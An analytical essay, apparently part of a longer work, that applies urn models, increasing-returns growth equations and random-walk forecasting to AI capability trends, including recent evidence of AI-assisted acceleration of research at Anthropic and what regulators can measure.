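Even if the dominant approach is the best one now, it can receive too much of the research. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the leading technology, although society would benefit from keeping alternatives alive. Whoever maintains an alternative bears the cost, but others get much of the benefit if circumstances change. This justifies some public funding for a diversity of approaches, even if deep learning became dominant entirely on merit.

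### Urns inside algorithms

Urn models fit some algorithms exactly, but these models are about what AI systems select, not how AI advances. Franchini shows that several published models of algorithmic feedback have the same urn function:

f(x) = a₁x^q / [a₁x^q + a₂(1 − x)^q]

Here q measures how strongly past success counts, and a₁ and a₂ are fixed advantages of the two options. The models differ in what a ball is:

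| Algorithm | A ball | Case of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending two items to one user | A click | Equal advantages, with q as the popularity bias |
| Sending police patrols where past patrols found crime | A recorded incident | q = 1, with the advantages as the chances of finding an incident on a visit |
| Choosing between two options in proportion to past rewards | A reward | q = 1, with the advantages as the chances of a reward |
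| Repeating a yes-or-no risk assessment | A decision | q = 1 and equal advantages, which is Pólya's urn |
| Citing one of two competing sources | A citation | q = 1, with the advantages as the weight that each citation adds |

For patrols, the model counts only visits that find an incident. Suppose officers find one on 50 per cent of visits to one area and 40 per cent to another. With equal numbers of visits, the first area would have about 56 per cent of recorded incidents. But when past records determine where officers go next, the first area's share keeps rising. If both areas start with ten records and we ignore chance, the first has 64 per cent of the records by the time the second has 100, and 85 per cent by the time the second has 10,000. Its share tends to 100 per cent, although officers never stop visiting the other area.

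The same mathematics helps an algorithm find the more rewarding of two options, since the algorithm gradually concentrates on the better one. With patrols, it exaggerates a modest difference between two places. The risk assessment model has no such difference to exaggerate. It starts with one decision of each kind, so two identical copies can settle permanently at very different rates of yes decisions.

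The recommendation model is an urn only in its simplest form, where q works like the exponent γ in the earlier urns. If q is above 1, one item eventually gets every click. The full version also uses similarities between users, so the probability that an item gets the next click depends on more than its share of past clicks.

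## Whether AI capability trends fit either model

An urn model can describe how vendors, chips and research topics compete, because each holds a share of a total. Capability isn't a share, since one AI system can improve without another getting worse, so an urn model doesn't fit it. A chaotic attractor doesn't fit either, because capability keeps rising and an attractor is bounded.

Two ideas from these models do apply to AI. Progress might lead to more progress, as popularity leads to more popularity in an urn model, and the rate of progress, unlike the level of capability, could stay within bounds and fluctuate chaotically.

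### Increasing returns in level

Under increasing returns to adoption, a technology with many users attracts the next user more easily. Under increasing returns in level, a technology that is already good is easier to improve. The simplest equation for this is

X′ = gX^φ

X is the level of capability, X′ is its rate of change, and φ measures how strongly the level affects further improvement. The growth rate, X′/X, equals gX^(φ−1), so it falls as X rises if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ is 1, and rises if φ is above 1. Here are three cases that all start at X = 1 and grow by 10 per cent a year at first:

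| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 7.4 | Infinite |

At φ = 1.5, each doubling takes about 29 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. In general, X diverges after 1/[(φ − 1)g] years. No real capability becomes infinite, so something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of chips, has to slow growth before then. The table also shows that the curves are hard to tell apart early on, with the highest and lowest differing by only 14 per cent after five years.

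Rubin's timers for the urn with weights k^γ follow the same equation, with γ in place of φ. The timers run in artificial time, because the urn model uses only the order in which balls are added, whereas the equation for capability describes change in real time and applies even if the field contains a single company.

If two companies cannot copy each other, φ also determines how one's lead over the other changes. Suppose one starts 10 per cent ahead. At φ = 1.5, the leader's capability becomes infinite in the model after 19 years, by which time the follower's has grown 460-fold. At φ = 0.5, the lead shrinks to 5 per cent after 20 years. So one company could pull away from the others even if nobody chose its product because it was popular, although in practice AI companies learn a good deal from one another.

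### A faster trend since 2024

The best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI cautions that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, called the model's time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 (3.6-fold growth per year), but every 89 days since 2024 (17-fold). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months (8-fold), so estimates of recent annual growth differ by a factor of two. The newest values are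 also the least certain. Globaia, a website, puts the longest time horizon at about 17 hours in April 2026 and notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

The two measures agree fairly well. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that the length of task models complete 80 per cent of the time doubles with every five index points. That means a doubling every 230 days at 8 points a year, and every 130 days at 14. But both measures depend heavily on programming, so their agreement is less independent confirmation than it seems.

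Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a break by fitting eight curves to four measures: Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems). The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which diverges at a finite date as X does when φ is above 1. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, scored the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

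Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines fit the other three best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep accelerating fit almost as well, so this doesn't rule out a hyperbola.

More recent data count somewhat against the idea that capability is improving itself with φ well above 1. If it were, we would expect the top score to rise faster and faster, but Epoch AI finds that it has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A single bend followed by two years of steady progress looks more like the arrival of a better method.

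### A doubling inside one company

Evidence of a possible second break appeared in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train models.

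Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, again with great uncertainty. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look exceptional.

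Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

The result depends heavily on whether unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule this reading out.

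Naam objects that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. For example, if the frontier rises by 14 points in a year and a company closes a 7-point gap in that time, the company gains 21 points, 50% more than the frontier, even though the frontier has not sped up. A company can't keep catching up once it is in front, so data from the next year should show how much of the doubling this explains.

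### Smooth indices and sudden scores

Single benchmarks often jump while the index rises smoothly. The statistical model behind Epoch AI's mathematics measure explains why. The probability that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model that is 4 units below the difficulty answers correctly about 2 per cent of the time, and one that is 4 units above it, 98 per cent. If ability rises by one unit every three months, a test made up of equally hard questions sits near zero for a long time, goes from 12 to 88 per cent within a year, and then stops registering progress. An index that combines easy and hard tests rises steadily throughout.

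ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive games, is a recent example. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5 per cent in March 2026, 30 per cent on 24 July and 63 per cent on 3 September. If we treat these scores as probabilities, the odds of success rose about 85-fold in the first four months and about fourfold in the next six weeks, so they roughly tripled each month in both intervals. Three scores can't establish a steady rate, but they show that a score can rise from 0.5 to 63 per cent without a sudden change in the underlying ability.

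Conversely, a smooth index can hide a real jump in one skill, because the other benchmarks dilute it. Equal steps on the index also may not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability*, an essay on these measures, compares them with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Whether progress is accelerating can therefore depend on the scale. For example, a horizon that doubles every four months accelerates when measured in hours, but its logarithm rises in a straight line.

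### What could cause a break

A new method, extra spending, feedback and changes in measurement can all bend a trend, but they should leave different traces:

| Cause | Expected trace |
|---|---|
| A new method | Faster progress from the date of the method, at a new steady rate, on the tasks it suits |
| More spending | Progress that speeds up and slows down with the growth of compute and staff |
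| Feedback above a threshold | Progress that keeps speeding up even when chips and staff stay the same |
| Measurement | A break that disappears on other benchmarks or another scale |

The 2024 break in the trend looks most like the effect of a new method. It coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, the fields where Epoch AI found the acceleration. Epoch AI found no break on the WeirdML benchmark, perhaps because the same training helps less when a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break.

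The effect of spending is harder to separate from the effect of method, since reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. But a steady rise in compute can't by itself explain a break in the trend. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, which covers the years before and after the break.

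Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration at Anthropic. Their finding is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments, but it is harder to reconcile with METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The redacted evidence might settle the disagreement.

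### Whether research feedback can sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration. Its main variable is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute developers need to reach a given capability. Efficiency can affect further improvement directly, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder, and indirectly, by making AI more capable and therefore more useful in research.

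Cunningham and his colleagues express each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Suppose that 1 per cent more efficiency directly raises the rate of improvement by s per cent and raises AI capability by p per cent, and that 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of improvement by q per cent. The total effect is

φ = s + pq

and, if the elasticities stay constant, this is the φ in X′ = gX^φ. For example, if s = 0.4, p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, then φ is 0.8 and acceleration dies out. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, q rises to 1.6, φ becomes 1.2, and acceleration sustains itself. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where the loop through AI was absent, economists have estimated values well below 1.

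Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on Epoch AI's index must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent to meet the threshold. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but appears to be strengthening. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call this calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

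METR's later finding doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. AI can double the pace of research once without raising it further, and the company's staff and computing power were growing at the same time. The surveys are also inconclusive. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier. A real doubling would meet the 15 per cent threshold only if the index had risen by less than 5 points in those months. METR considers the answers very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress.

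Feedback can also accelerate progress only temporarily. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, the total compute needed falls to 50.5% of its original level, so overall efficiency almost doubles. Further improvement in the same process would then save almost no more compute. While the acceleration lasted, the data would look like the beginning of a runaway acceleration.

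Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the opposing case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. In the future they consider, AI does all the research, so better software amounts to more researchers even if the number of chips stays fixed. They argue that this feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and that developers might find ways around slow training runs and expensive experiments.

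In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, if research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, acceleration sustains itself when the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort is above 1. Existing estimates of efficiency growth range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If research effort has grown 3.3-fold a year, in line with the number of chips, the ratio is between 0.92 (ln 3/ln 3.3) and 1.93 (ln 10/ln 3.3). These estimates are therefore consistent with either outcome, even under full automation and before counting any bottleneck in experiments.

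Some forecasters have nevertheless revised their dates substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of this below 4 per cent for November 2026. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027. They are right to treat such a large miss as evidence against their earlier model. But one of their methods keeps only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, and METR's range is also consistent with a much smaller number. If the total acceleration is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of it, the AI contribution is about 1.24.

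Evidence from ordinary work suggests otherwise. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, whereas benchmark trends imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long. A constant 33-fold gap would matter little to long-range forecasts, since it amounts to five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. Naam also claims that the gap at OpenAI is growing, which would matter more. This could partly be because researchers hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate even as ability rose.

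*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) broadened METR's own tests in November. Newsroom America reports that progress remained exponential on some capabilities, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If choosing what to study is the part of research that AI does badly, that weakness could end a spurt of progress.

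### A random walk as the baseline

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), forecast the costs of 53 technologies with a random walk with drift. The logarithm of cost changes by a constant average amount each year, plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The best forecast simply extends the average past change. In the simplest version, with independent shocks of standard deviation K and an average estimated from m past periods, the variance of the error after τ periods is

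K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the error in the estimated drift. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for correlation between successive shocks.

We can apply the simple version to Epoch AI's index, which gives scores of 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024, 142.7 for o1 in December, 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and 147.1 for o3 in April. At a steady 14 points a year, the score would have risen by 3.7, 4.0 and 0.6 points, but it rose by 6.0, 2.0 and 2.4. Each rise differed from the steady trend by about 2 points, so 2 points a quarter is a reasonable first guess for K.

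With two years of quarterly data, the index is forecast to rise 7 points after six months (standard deviation 3.2) and 28 points after two years (standard deviation 8). If the doubling at Anthropic spread to the whole public frontier, after six months the index would be 7 points, or more than two standard deviations, above the forecast, so public data could reveal a real doubling fairly soon.

The evidence for a break in 2024 is weaker by this standard. If K is 2, and there are two years of data on either side, chance alone would give the difference between the two rates a standard deviation of 4 points a year. The observed difference was 7. A random walk with no break would produce a difference at least that large about 8 per cent of the time, and more often if we chose the date of the break after seeing the data. Epoch AI's comparison doesn't rule out this explanation, because none of its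 eight curves was a random walk. But K is probably smaller than 2, because part of each miss is measurement error, which doesn't accumulate. If K is 1, chance would almost never produce a difference of 7.

### Too few models for a Lyapunov exponent

The growth rate of capability could in principle be chaotic, but the record is far too short to test this. From February 2024, when GPT-4 lost the lead, to June 2026, new models took the top score 17 times, or about once every seven weeks. By the rule used for patent records, following small errors on an attractor of dimension 2 takes at least 100 observations, which here are increases in the top score. Collecting that many at this pace would take more than 13 years, and collecting enough for an attractor of dimension 3 would take about 135 years.

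The scores are also too imprecise for estimating a Lyapunov exponent. At 14 points a year, the index rises by about 2 points in seven weeks, while the 90 per cent confidence interval for o1-mini is 5 points wide. The small differences that the estimate has to follow would therefore be mostly measurement error. Interpolating daily scores would add no information. If the trend changed in 2024, the earlier and later increases wouldn't belong to the same attractor.

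### What forecasters and regulators can use

Urn models are almost useless for forecasting AI capability, because they predict who leads, not how capable the leader is. A regulator can still use them to judge whether a vendor or chip maker is becoming hard to displace, and Arthur's advice to intervene early applies to that problem.

If the growth rate were chaotic, only short-range forecasts would be reliable. The random walk also gives wider errors at longer horizons, and it doesn't require showing that the growth rate is chaotic. It is therefore the better default until a chaotic model forecasts more accurately.

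A regulator can use the feedback equation to decide what to measure. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Each of these figures would help a competitor less than the techniques themselves would, and together they would narrow the range for φ.

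Lawmakers could also attach duties to a threshold, but someone has to decide when a company has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A delay matters more when progress is fast. During a six-month review, the index would rise by 7 points at the current public rate and by 14 if the rate doubled.

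*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Noam Kolt, Michal Shur-Ofry and Reuven Cohen, 2025) recommends early intervention that regulators can scale up, institutions that adapt, and risk thresholds that trigger a timely response. The feedback equation supports intervening early if φ is above 1. In the example with φ = 1.5, halving g at the start delays the divergence of capability by 20 years. Halving it after 18 years, when capability has grown 100-fold and is two years from diverging, delays the divergence by only two years. If φ is below 1, capability does not diverge in finite time, and a regulator loses much less by waiting for better data.
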